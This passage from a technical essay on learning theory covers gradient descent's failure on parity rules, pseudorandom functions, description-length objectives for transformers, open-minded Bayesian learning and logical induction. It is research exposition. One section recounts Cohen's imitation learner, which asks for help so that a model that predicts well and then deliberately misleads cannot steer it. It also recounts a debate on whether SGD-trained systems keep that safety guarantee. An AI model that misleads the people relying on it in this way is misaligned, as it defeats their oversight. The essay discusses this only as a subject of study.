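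The true rule enters only through the average of h(x)gⱼ(x), which measures how well the rule correlates with gⱼ. A network can have a strong correlation with one rule, but not with many rules at once. The 2ᵈ parity rules on d bits are all uncorrelated with one another, and there are as many rules as inputs, so they behave like a full set of perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all the rules add up to the average of gⱼ(x)². The average rule gets 1/2ᵈ of that total. Summing over all the parameters gives

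variance of the gradient across rules ≤ G²/2ᵈ,

where G² is the average squared length of the output's slope vector.

For 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the rule is typically no longer than about G/33,000. Estimating a gradient from m random examples adds noise of roughly G/√m, so the batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are different inputs, for that part to be as large as the noise. Gaussian elimination needs about 40 examples to find the rule.

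This bound holds for any architecture at any fixed setting of the parameters, so making a network deeper or wider does not avoid it. The same theorem covers any large set of uncorrelated functions. The problem is also not limited to strings of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar result for functions that vary periodically with a weighted sum of the inputs, when the inputs come from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian.

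The randomness of the rule is essential, however. If engineers know in advance that the rule uses every position, they can choose a recurrent network (one that reads its input a step at a time) that can learn it.

### Special networks and extra labels

The 2017 theorem concerns the average gradient over all inputs, but SGD uses a few examples at a time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) emphasises that the theorem therefore does not prove that SGD must fail. The right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from exact gradients on a list of random inputs.

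Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that SGD itself can do the extracting if someone designs the starting network for that purpose. If some algorithm can solve a learning problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, they can construct a network of polynomial size whose training emulates that algorithm. The starting weights encode the algorithm but no information about which function produced the data. SGD reads one example per step, and its updates carry out the computation. For example, the right starting weights could make training perform Gaussian elimination.

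The result depends on using small batches. Abbe and Sandon also derived a lower bound on the error when each step averages over m examples and includes some random noise of size σ:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. For parity rules on 30 bits, it is 2⁻³⁰, the chance of drawing the same rule twice. J measures how far the gradients would move the network if the labels were random. If J/σ is 10 and the batches are very large, the error cannot fall below about 0.445, barely better than guessing. With a batch size of m = 1, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound does not restrict the error.

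Rules that use only a few positions are easier to learn because there are fewer of them. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30, but about 155 million to choose 15. Under the theorem's constraints, full-batch gradient descent can learn parity rules on k positions efficiently if and only if k stays constant as the inputs get longer.

Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that in practice there may be no obvious reason to run an algorithm through SGD instead of running it directly. Their result, that every efficient learner is SGD from some starting point, resembles the observation that every learner is Bayesian under some prior. Neither explains why ordinary networks succeed, but their result means that any proof of SGD's limits has to include assumptions about the starting point, the noise or the batches.

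Ordinary training starts from random weights, drawn the same way for every input position. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to argue that if no choice of starting weights works for a randomly chosen rule, random starting weights will also fail on a typical fixed rule. They conjecture more generally that training from random weights fails when the target is almost uncorrelated with the functions that random networks compute.

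Extra labels can also make parity learnable. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) considers parity rules that use half of the input positions, and adds labels for intermediate results to the training data. Each label then depends on only a small, fixed number of bits that the network already has. A simple network can reach any desired accuracy with a number of gradient updates that grows polynomially with the input length. Without the extra labels, it does little better than guessing unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

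The bound on the gradient's variance helps explain the difference. If an intermediate label is the parity of two of the 30 input bits, there are only 435 candidates for that step, and the bound rises from about a billionth of G² to G²/435.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures. Each input was a set of k images of a sloping line, and the label depended on whether the number of lines sloping in one direction was odd or even. They trained one network on this label alone for 20,000 steps, and another for only 2,500 steps on both this label and the slope of each line. The second learned much faster, and for larger k the first made no visible progress.

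Whoever supplies intermediate labels must already know a good deal about the rule, whereas the Bayesian learner finds it from the final answers alone. Human writing contains many worked solutions, so networks trained on text may get some of this help without anyone planning it, but these results do not measure how much.

### Patterns that no efficient learner can find

Gaussian elimination solves the parity problem quickly, so the failure on parity is specific to gradient methods run from ordinary starting points. Cryptography also provides patterns that no efficient learner can learn.

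A pseudorandom function combines an input with a short secret key and returns, say, one bit. Anyone who has the key can compute it quickly, but without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. If an efficient learner could study examples of the function and then predict new outputs noticeably better than chance, we could use it to tell the two apart by training it on an unknown source and checking its predictions. It would be right more than half the time on the function and half the time on coin tosses. By definition no efficient procedure can do this, so no such learner exists. The argument applies to SGD and to any other learning method that runs in a practical amount of time.

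A Bayesian with unlimited time can learn to predict the outputs. If the key has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ candidates, and about 138 outputs are enough to reduce the expected number of wrong keys that still fit to 0.001. But a computer that checked 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Solomonoff's predictor works even if the pseudorandom function is not specified in advance, and its total loss is at most the length of a program that contains the function and the key, up to a constant. A large enough network could also predict perfectly by storing the key in its parameters, but no practical training method can find those parameters.

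Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

The table separates limits on gradient methods from limits on all efficient learners. It includes parity with some incorrect labels, which is harder than parity with correct labels because Gaussian elimination combines equations and so spreads each error to many other equations.

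| Problem | Comparing every hypothesis | Best efficient method | Gradient descent from an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parity rule, 30 bits | About 40 examples | About 40 examples | No progress in the 2017 experiment |
| Parity with some wrong labels | Works with more examples | None known for long inputs | No better than without the errors |
| Parity with intermediate labels | Works | Works | Works in polynomially many updates |
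| Pseudorandom function, 128-bit key | About 140 examples, but trillions of years | None, if the function is secure | None, if the function is secure |

These limits affect what a theory of practical learning could prove. In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) looked for a counterpart to Solomonoff induction for agents with limited resources. He proposed a way to give credit to imperfect models, but said it left open how to find them, and that we still need to understand the foundations of search methods other than brute force. One commenter replied that if one-way functions exist, some learning problems are intractable for everyone, so any bound covering all learning problems must be at least exponential. The commenter thought this was why general bounds for neural networks are so much worse than the networks' actual performance.

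An efficient learner therefore cannot have Solomonoff's guarantee of small regret against every short program, even when only fast programs are considered. Any similar guarantee for such a learner has to exclude some of these short, fast programs, and a useful theory would identify which programs a given search can find.

### A simplicity objective for transformers

A network might fail to find a simple rule because its training never rewards simplicity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using a loss based on the ideal theory.

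Their starting point is minimum description length, which here adds the length of a model's description to its log loss on the labels. The length of the description depends on a prior over the network's weights, and a badly chosen prior could make some simple functions very expensive. For inputs X and labels Y, the ideal total is

the minimum over functions f of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f),

where p(Y | X; f) is the probability that f gives to the labels. Shaw and colleagues proved that there are priors for transformers whose best total approaches this ideal as the networks get more layers and room for longer inputs. As usual in this theory, a constant that does not depend on the data may remain.

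The proof turns a transformer into a computer:

1. A compiler called ALTA translates an interpreter for a universal machine into fixed transformer weights.
2. The program to run goes into a row of adjustable entries in front of the input.
3. The number of layers limits how many steps the program can take, and the length of the row limits its memory.
4. The prior charges |z| bits for a program z of that length, so short programs are cheap.

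Such a rigid prior is unsuitable for gradient descent, so Shaw and colleagues also constructed a smooth version. It represents belief about each weight as a mixture of Gaussians and minimises the objective J from variational training, with the KL divergence from the prior as the length of the model's description. Large groups of weights share a prior, which is also a mixture of Gaussians and adapts during training, so a network has a short description if its weights cluster around a few values. Every layer uses the same weights, so a longer computation does not need a longer description. The unused part of the program row adds nothing to the description length, because belief about it can stay equal to the prior.

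The experiment tested whether transformers could tell if sequences longer than those in training contained an odd or even number of 1s. A solution built by hand with ALTA showed that the objective had a good minimum.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Description of the model (bits) | Log loss on training data (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
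| Random | Log loss alone | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly ranks the hand-built network above the one trained from a random start, assigning the first less than a thousand bits and the second more than 3,000 times as many. But the optimiser did not find the lower-scoring solution or anything close to it, and the network trained from a random start did only slightly better on longer sequences than one trained without the new objective.

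This failure differs from the one with hidden parity rules. The rule here always counts every position, so the argument about the average gradient does not apply directly. All the networks fitted the training data, but the searches found other functions that agreed with the rule on short sequences. Exhaustive comparison would have given those functions little weight because their descriptions were so long.

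Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler case, a two-layer network trained to copy its input. Training from a random start again failed to find the solution with a short description. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, but during training the prior collapsed into a single broad peak, so the weights took many bits to describe. They suggest trying optimisation methods that discourage this collapse, or different objectives with the same guarantee.

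More conventional methods come close to the theoretical ideal. Rounding the weights, adjusting the length of the program row and reusing the same weights in every layer together keep the penalty to at most |z| plus the logarithm of the maximum row length, up to a constant. Unless all three are used, the upper bound on the penalty grows with the total number of parameters, however simple the function is.

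The experiments cover two small tasks, and a better optimiser might well solve both. But no efficient optimiser can minimise this objective on every data set if pseudorandom functions exist. Given enough outputs of such a function, the shortest description is a program containing the key. An efficient optimiser that always found a description nearly that short could distinguish these outputs from coin tosses, which almost never have a short description. A good objective can therefore remove the need for an arbitrary prior without making the search easy in general.

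### Whether strong learners will compare many hypotheses

Researchers also disagree about whether better learners will come closer to full Bayesian comparison. Cohen's post led to a long argument about this in 2021. His paper described a program that learns to imitate a person. It keeps many models of that person, weights them by Bayes' rule, and asks for help when plausible models make different predictions. This protects it from a model that predicts well for a long time and then deliberately misleads it, but only if the true model has positive weight.

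Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that such a guarantee would apply to the systems people build. He argued that with almost any amount of computing power, engineers would get more from an efficient local search such as SGD than from anything resembling exhaustive comparison. The Bayesian learner is safe because it keeps track of a huge number of hypotheses. A local search returns the model that is easiest to find among those that behave well, so it may not find a correct model even if one exists. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, similarly compared training a network to looking for the single most probable hypothesis, and expected efficient algorithms to run just one hypothesis most of the time.

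Cohen replied that generating hypotheses is a central part of intelligence. Ideal Bayesian reasoning does it by brute force, but a more efficient reasoner could skip obviously wrong hypotheses and reach nearly the same posterior. If it skipped plausible ones, it would predict less well. He expected a strong learner's search to be a messy collection of heuristics that could find any model a person could think of. Looking near the current best model would be one useful heuristic, but a strict rule against looking further would hold the learner back. He pointed out that even understanding an ambiguous remark requires considering two quite different readings and perhaps asking which one the speaker meant.

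Hubinger gave evolution as a counterexample. It is a local search and does not itself reason about the world, yet it produced people who do. He did not think SGD could do science directly, but he thought it could find a network that does. Cohen developed a similar idea, that although training is a local search, the trained network need not search locally. It could consider several different models of the world within a single computation and compare them before answering.

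A person who recognises parity examples as equations can solve them without trying one rule after another. Language models trained by gradient descent can now write a program for Gaussian elimination, although gradient descent on the parity examples alone would fail to find the rule. This supports Cohen's expectation that strong learners will consider hypotheses far from their current one, and Hubinger's that SGD can produce such learners.

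A trained network that weighs several possibilities still lacks the guarantee of a Bayesian mixture. The prior and Bayes' rule determine the weight of each hypothesis in the mixture, but the weight a network gives each possibility depends on whatever procedure it learned in training. That procedure might drop the correct hypothesis early or never generate it, and no known theorem puts a lower limit on that hypothesis's weight.

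Kosoy rejected the sharp contrast between Bayesian learning and SGD, arguing that any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian inference in the sense that it needs few examples relative to some sufficiently rich prior. The difficult part is proving this for a particular algorithm. Hubinger agreed that SGD must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but did not think that error bounds would follow. The parity results show that Kosoy's claim depends heavily on which priors count as "sufficiently rich". A Bayesian with a modest prior, spread over all parity rules on 30 bits, needs only about 40 examples, but ordinary gradient training does not come close to matching that.

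Kosoy also suggested training several networks from different random starts, or adding noise to the search, to get something like a list of the most probable hypotheses. How closely the networks found by SGD match such a list is partly an empirical question. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, so training more of them would add little variety. A mixture of ten networks that all miss the parity rule will also miss it.

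## Foundations for learners that add hypotheses as they go

A Bayesian mixture can never learn a hypothesis that was left out at the start, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a probability, and a weight of zero stays zero whatever the data. Solomonoff induction avoids this by including every program from the start, but a learner on a real computer has to begin with a short list of hypotheses and add to it. Several theories address which guarantees are still possible for such a learner.

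### The problem of new theories

Philosophers call this gap in Bayes' rule the problem of new theories. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) argues that every scientist faces it, because no scientist has a complete list of hypotheses. Bayes' theorem leads to the correct hypothesis only if the list contains it. Otherwise, it yields plausibilities, which reflect how useful each hypothesis is for describing the data. The regret bound for mixtures is consistent with this view because it does not require any hypothesis to be true, but it compares the mixture only with hypotheses already on the list.

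One part of the problem, reweighting the old hypotheses when a new one is added, is easy. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) points out that adding a hypothesis, which the statistician Dennis Lindley described as "extending the conversation", leaves the ratios between the old ones unchanged. In the first section's example, the posterior weights after 0101 were 8/9 for "alternate" and 1/9 for "fair coin". If someone now adds a third hypothesis with a weight of 1/10, the old weights shrink to 8/10 and 1/10, and "alternate" is still eight times as probable as "fair coin".

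It is harder to decide how much weight the new hypothesis should get, and whether it should get credit for fitting data that its author had already seen. Scientists often count old observations in favour of a new theory, but if the author designed the theory to fit those observations, this uses them twice.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

In 2016, the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed an "open-minded" form of Bayesian learning that allows new hypotheses to arrive at any time. They built on a suggestion that Abner Shimony made in 1970, to add a "catch-all" hypothesis that stands for everything nobody has thought of yet. They described three versions:

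- In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior weight and assigns probabilities to the data, but both are symbols without values. They remain in every calculation.
- In the silent version, the agent considers only the hypotheses on its current list. When a new one arrives, the agent can give it any posterior weight and shrinks the others to make room.
- In the hybrid version, the catch-all holds a reserve of prior weight. A newcomer takes its prior from the reserve, and Bayes' rule then calculates its posterior from the data so far.

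If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, provided that new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If false hypotheses can keep arriving forever, all these versions of the open-minded Bayesian can fail.

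The failure is simplest in the silent version. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has this hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a weight of 20%. Each time, the agent's probability for tails rises to at least 20%, so its predictions never settle on the true value of 10%.

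The hybrid version limits the total prior weight of all newcomers, but they can still spoil the agent's predictions. Suppose the coin is fair, the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, and the reserve holds the other 1/2. After ten tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives those ten outcomes a probability of 1 and gives heads a probability of 0.9 on the next toss. It gets half the reserve, a prior of 1/4. The true hypothesis gave the ten outcomes a probability of only 1/1,024, so the newcomer's posterior weight is 512 times as large, and the agent now expects heads with a probability of about 0.9. The next newcomer can get a prior of only 1/8, but one more toss before it arrives makes up for the smaller prior, so this can continue forever.

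The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would receive priors too small to give them much chance. Sterkenburg and de Heide see the opposite danger, that new theories can keep gaining too much weight.

In this example, the true hypothesis always keeps its prior of 1/2, which would guarantee success for an ordinary mixture. The guarantee fails here because the new hypotheses were not in the mixture when the agent made its earlier predictions. A mixture that had included them from the start would have predicted the first ten tosses very well. The agent weights them as if it had used that mixture, although its own predictions were no better than chance. A prior based on program length would make this failure harder to produce, since a hypothesis that stores 1,000 random tosses needs about 1,000 bits to write down.

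Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is a "forward-looking" agent, which keeps the reserve but treats each new hypothesis as if it had made the same predictions as the agent itself up to that point, so the data so far neither raise nor lower the new hypothesis's weight. They prove that once the true hypothesis is on the list, this agent's probabilities for the next symbol converge to the true ones with probability one, however many false hypotheses are added later. They conjecture that a stronger form of convergence, covering events any distance into the future, also holds.

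The proof assumes that some fixed rule, possibly unknown to the agent, determines which hypotheses arrive after each possible sequence of data and how much weight they get. The theory does not cover where the hypotheses come from or when the agent should look for more. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that in practice people look for a new hypothesis when the data do not fit the current ones, and leave this to future work.

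### Prediction with a growing set of experts

The idea of copying the agent's past predictions comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning. An expert is any source of predictions, and its guarantees hold for every sequence, however the data are generated. Sterkenburg and de Heide credit the copying idea to Chernov and Vovk, who proposed it in 2009.

Suppose a hypothesis ν joins after 1,000 symbols with w = 1/16 of the total prior weight. Let x be the first 1,000 symbols, y the symbols that follow, and ρ the agent's predictor. For the calculation, we can imagine that ν was present from the start and copied the agent until it joined. This doesn't change any past prediction, because adding a copy of an average to the average leaves it the same. The first line of the regret bound's proof therefore applies:

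ρ(xy) ≥ w × ρ(x) × ν(y given x).

Dividing both sides by ρ(x) gives

ρ(y given x) ≥ w × ν(y given x).

Taking logarithms as before, we find that the agent's regret against ν from symbol 1,001 onwards is at most log₂(1/w) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however long the sequence continues. Hypotheses added later do not weaken this bound as long as their prior weight comes from the reserve. The bound does not cover the first 1,000 symbols, on which the agent may have predicted far worse than ν would have.

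For example, suppose an agent uses Laplace's formula to estimate how likely the next symbol is to differ from the last. In the sequence 0010 repeated, switches and non-switches are equally common, and the formula never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. The agent uses this formula alone until someone notices the pattern after 1,000 symbols and adds the hypothesis "repeat 0010" with a weight of 1/16.

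| When "repeat 0010" joins | Loss on the first 1,000 symbols | Loss on all later symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Never (switching formula alone) | At least 1,000 bits | At least 1 bit per symbol |
| After 1,000 symbols | At least 1,000 bits | At most 4 bits in total |
| At the start | At most 4 bits | At most 4 bits, including the first 1,000 symbols |

The new hypothesis needs only four more symbols to gain more than half the total weight, because each one at least doubles its weight relative to the formula's. If it had received credit for predicting the earlier data, it would have held most of the weight immediately. Ignoring old data therefore increases the loss when the new hypothesis is good, but by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Giving credit for old data can increase the loss with no such limit when new hypotheses are designed to fit the past.

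### Agents with evolving hypothesis classes

An agent that can add hypotheses with little computation still needs a source of new ones. *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2013) includes this source in its model. The agent has an implicit distribution over all possible theories. It never writes down the probabilities, and the distribution exists only as a process that occasionally produces a theory, much as a scientific community does. The agent explicitly works with only a small set of theories that the process has produced and observations have not yet refuted.

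These theories consist of laws, each of which predicts some features of the next observation and need not predict the rest. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an agent in its office wants coffee. One set of laws predicts that certain actions will take it to the coffee machine. Separate correlations give the probability that the machine is crowded, which is lower after five on a Friday. At first, the agent may also have a law predicting that the same actions lead to the street, which it rules out by trying them.

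The agent acts optimistically by picking, from all the combinations of laws that still fit the data, the one under which it can expect the most reward, and following the best plan for it. If an observation contradicts the prediction, at least one law is wrong and the agent discards it, so there can never be more contradictions than laws introduced so far. Once the correct laws are in the set, this also limits the agent's errors.

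This bound requires the laws to be deterministic, so that one contrary observation refutes them. It also gets weaker with every wrong law produced before the right one. If the process produces a million wrong laws first, the theorem still applies, but the agent may make a million errors.

Sunehag and Hutter also describe what an ideal process would do. The probability that it suggests a law τ after a history h is

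P(τ suggested) = P(τ considered) × P(τ true given h).

The first factor, 2 to the power −K(τ given earlier suggestions), favours simple laws. Here K is the length of the shortest program that produces τ from the laws already suggested. A law that takes 30 bits to describe from scratch comes up about once in a billion draws. If it differs from an earlier law in only one detail, and five bits are enough to specify the change, it comes up once in 32 draws. The second factor favours laws that fit the evidence.

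Sunehag and Hutter use this model to answer a challenge from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who asked whether it is rational to believe the best available theory when there may be better ones that nobody has thought of. They accept that science falls short of the strict Bayesian standard and propose a weaker one. Under it, scientists should become more likely to propose a theory as evidence for it grows, they should judge the theory by the evidence once it is proposed, and their experiments should eventually expose the wrong theories. Old evidence still matters because it affects which theories people propose. The forward-looking rule allows this, since it excludes old evidence only when setting a new theory's weight.

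The ideal process is no easier to run than Solomonoff induction. It uses K, which is incomputable, and the probability that a law is true given the evidence, which is what a Bayesian with a complete list of hypotheses would calculate. Sunehag and Hutter expect any practical process to produce mostly variations on earlier suggestions. They also assume that the agent already has suitable features for stating its laws, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

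### Logical induction

Even with the right hypothesis, a learner needs time to work out what that hypothesis predicts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose output depends on the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure of the output, and can work it out without observing anything new. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, this follows logically from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

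A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. Its definition uses an imaginary market:

1. A deductive process publishes a growing list of proven statements. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
2. On each day, the inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%.
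3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, depending on current and past prices. It must work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. To value a trader's shares, we consider every way of labelling statements true or false that does not conflict, by simple logic, with what the deductive process has published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without end.

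The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day and make 50 cents on each once the proof appears. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, and the deductive process then publishes "A or B". The trader paid $5, and its shares are now worth at least $10.

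A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, some statements would have no stable price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought this statement whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it whenever the price was 50 cents or more would always profit. If the trader's orders change gradually from buying to selling, it does not trade at some price in between.

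Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Many other results follow from the single criterion, usually because some trader could easily profit from a market that lacked the property in question. For example, prices must converge, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.

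Logical inductors can also recognise patterns in theorems before they are proved. Suppose a program can quickly write out a series of theorems, but proving them takes 1 day for the first, 10 for the second, 100 for the third and so on. The probability the inductor gives the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. In the limit, the probabilities it gives to strings of bits are at least a fixed fraction of those given by Solomonoff's predictor M.

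### How the construction admits traders

The existence proof describes an algorithm that adds one trader a day:

1. Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and put the resulting traders in a list. Trader k does nothing before day k.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scale down each copy's trades so that it can never lose more than its budget b.
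3. Combine all the copies into one large trader, multiplying each copy's trades by 2 to the power −(k + b).
4. On day n, choose prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The last step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It uses an adjustment that raises the price of every statement the large trader would buy and lowers the price of every statement it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, the theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm tries candidate prices until it finds some that are close enough.

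The large trader's total gain is therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Since each copy's losses are limited to its budget, all the copies together can cost it at most $2. If one copy gained G dollars, the large trader would gain at least 2 to the power −(k + b) times G, minus 2. This must be less than 1, so

G < 3 × 2^(k + b).

No single trader can make unlimited profits, which is what the criterion requires.

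The regret bound for mixtures has a similar interpretation. A gambler who bets according to hypothesis ν at odds set by the mixture ξ multiplies their money by ν(x)/ξ(x), which is at most 1/w, where w is the weight of ν in the mixture. In both cases, giving a trader or hypothesis more weight leaves less opportunity to profit from the predictor's mistakes.

The bound is too loose to be useful. For the 20th trader on the list, with a budget of $5, it is about $100 million. If that trader makes 50 cents a day from a wrong price, the bound allows the price to stay wrong for 200 million days. Most traders are much further down the list. If the list starts with the shortest programs, a 20-bit program comes after about a million others, so its weight is below 2 to the power −1,000,000. Different weights could improve these figures, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds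 are poor.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. For each candidate set of prices, it checks every way of labelling the traded statements true or false. Just 30 statements have about a billion possible labellings, and the number of traders grows every day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Putnam's argument still applies, because the inductor is computable. His three steps produce a sequence in which the inductor never prices the next symbol above 50 cents on the day it makes the prediction. This does not violate the criterion, because a trader would have to repeat the inductor's calculation to know which symbol to buy. That takes more than polynomial time, since the inductor has to be slower than every trader the criterion covers.

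Logical induction drops the requirement that a hypothesis predict everything. Its traders, which play the role of hypotheses, can bet on a few statements and ignore the rest. But it still gets its traders by listing every program, in an order unrelated to their usefulness.

### What a good generator would have to do

The guarantee for a growing set of experts makes the common gap easy to state. For a hypothesis i that joins after t symbols with weight w,

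total regret against i ≤ (regret over the first t symbols) + log₂(1/w).

The theory controls only the second term. The first depends on how soon the generator (whatever proposes the hypotheses) produces hypothesis i. A generator that proposes one program per symbol, starting with the shortest, reaches every program eventually, but it needs about a trillion symbols to reach a 40-bit program. A generator that only makes small changes to its current candidate may never find a hidden parity rule. Both cases are consistent with the theorems, which give no guarantees about a hypothesis that has not yet been proposed.

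Testing can reject bad hypotheses, but one that passes will predict new cases well only if the generator favoured suitable functions to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who picks functions at random from those that fit the training data and tests each one on held-out data. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, three of the function's values are known. Suppose the statistician holds out three more. A random function that fits the first three values has one chance in 6,859 of fitting the other three, so after several thousand attempts one will probably pass. Its values for the remaining 13 numbers are still random, so each has a 1/19 chance of being right.

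Ebtekar and colleagues point out that scientists often work this way. People who cannot write down a prior over all hypotheses can still make a series of guesses, and their sense of what is worth testing acts as an inductive bias. But the theory gives no guidance on which hypotheses to test.

The learner can also learn to generate hypotheses if it already has a list of generators to choose from. Suppose there are 1,000, and each gets an equal share of the prior weight to divide among its proposals. If the best generator proposes a hypothesis and gives it 1/16 of its share, the hypothesis has 1/16,000 of the total, and the learner's regret against it from then on is at most 14 bits. Knowing the best generator in advance would have reduced this bound to 4 bits. Not knowing it adds only about 10 bits to the bound, but running all the generators takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

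Experience can also improve a single generator. In Sunehag and Hutter's ideal process, every suggested law makes similar laws easier to find. This could greatly reduce the search if later problems resemble earlier ones.

However, a learner that learns to generate hypotheses still needs an initial bias. By the no-free-lunch argument about learning to learn, success on past problems is no evidence of success on the next one unless some series of problems are more likely than others. That assumption has to come from the list of 1,000 generators or the measure of similarity between laws. Identifying good generators also takes time, because a learner can judge a generator only by the proposals it has already made. If the best generator needs a million symbols to produce its first good hypothesis, the learner will have no evidence of its value until then.

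The reply still makes the problem smaller, because a designer no longer has to supply a good hypothesis for every task, and one good generator may serve for many. But the guarantee is now relative to the initial list of generators, as the original was to the initial list of hypotheses. Ebtekar and colleagues end this regress by preferring programs that are short given the information already available. Their ideal predictor includes all such programs at once and has unlimited time to run them, so it never needs a generator. For a learner with limited time, there is no comparable account of which hypotheses to try first.

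## Whether neural networks favour simple functions as the ideal does

A learner that cannot try every hypothesis needs a way to find good ones early, and some researchers think neural networks have one built in. They argue that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one even before training, much as Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to short programs.

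The comparison involves three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others:

- Random parameters produce simple functions much more often than complicated ones.
- SGD respects this bias, finding each function about as often as Bayes' rule would predict.
- The bias is the universal one, meaning that it matches Solomonoff's preference for short programs and not some narrower kind of simplicity.

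### Counting parameter settings

Lucius Bushnaq set out the argument in a talk, which he then debated with two other researchers, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* It starts with programs. Suppose every program is n bits long, and the machine ignores any bits it doesn't need. If a function needs only k particular bits, the other n − k can take any values, so 2^(n−k) of the 2ⁿ programs compute it. Their share is

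2^(n−k) / 2ⁿ = 2^(−k).

The share is the same whether the programs are 100 or 1,000 bits long. Choosing a long program at random therefore gives the same weights as Solomonoff's explicit preference for short ones.

In a network, the parameters take the place of the program. Suppose a small network has ten hidden units, each with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each weight takes 4 bits, for a total of 440 bits. If a function needs only one unit, we can fix that unit's 44 bits and switch off the other nine units by setting their outgoing weights to zero, which fixes another 36 bits. The remaining 360 bits have no effect, so at least 2^(−80) of all settings compute the function. If a function needs all ten units with exactly the right weights, only about 2^(−418) of all settings compute it, even after counting the different orders in which the units could appear.

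This would help a learner that drew random parameter settings until one fitted the data, a procedure known as guess and check. Suppose the true function has a 2^(−80) share of them, and call a function bad if it is wrong on at least 10% of inputs. A bad function fits m random examples with a probability of at most 0.9^m. After 570 examples, the bad functions that still fit have, on average, less than a hundredth of the true function's share, so the learner has about a 99% chance of drawing a function that is not bad. If the true function fixed all 440 bits, the learner would need about 2,940 examples for the same guarantee. Guess and check is far too slow in practice, since it could take about 10²⁴ draws, but it shows how a bias in the parameters can replace an explicit preference for simplicity.

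In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. As Ebtekar and colleagues describe it, a disproportionately large share of a wide network's parameter settings give functions that a much narrower network could compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to behave like a narrow network.

The step from programs to networks is still informal. Bushnaq said his argument involved a lot of "hand waving" and needed the network to act as a passable approximation of a universal machine with limited computing time. The counting argument works for programs because the machine completely ignores unused bits. In a network, someone has to show which parameters have no effect and how many bits it takes to switch them off.

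### The geometry near a solution

Real networks have nearly continuous parameters, so we must measure volumes instead of counting settings. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory does this. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means more of the nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

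The table shows three losses with two parameters, each between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Where it is zero | Share with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
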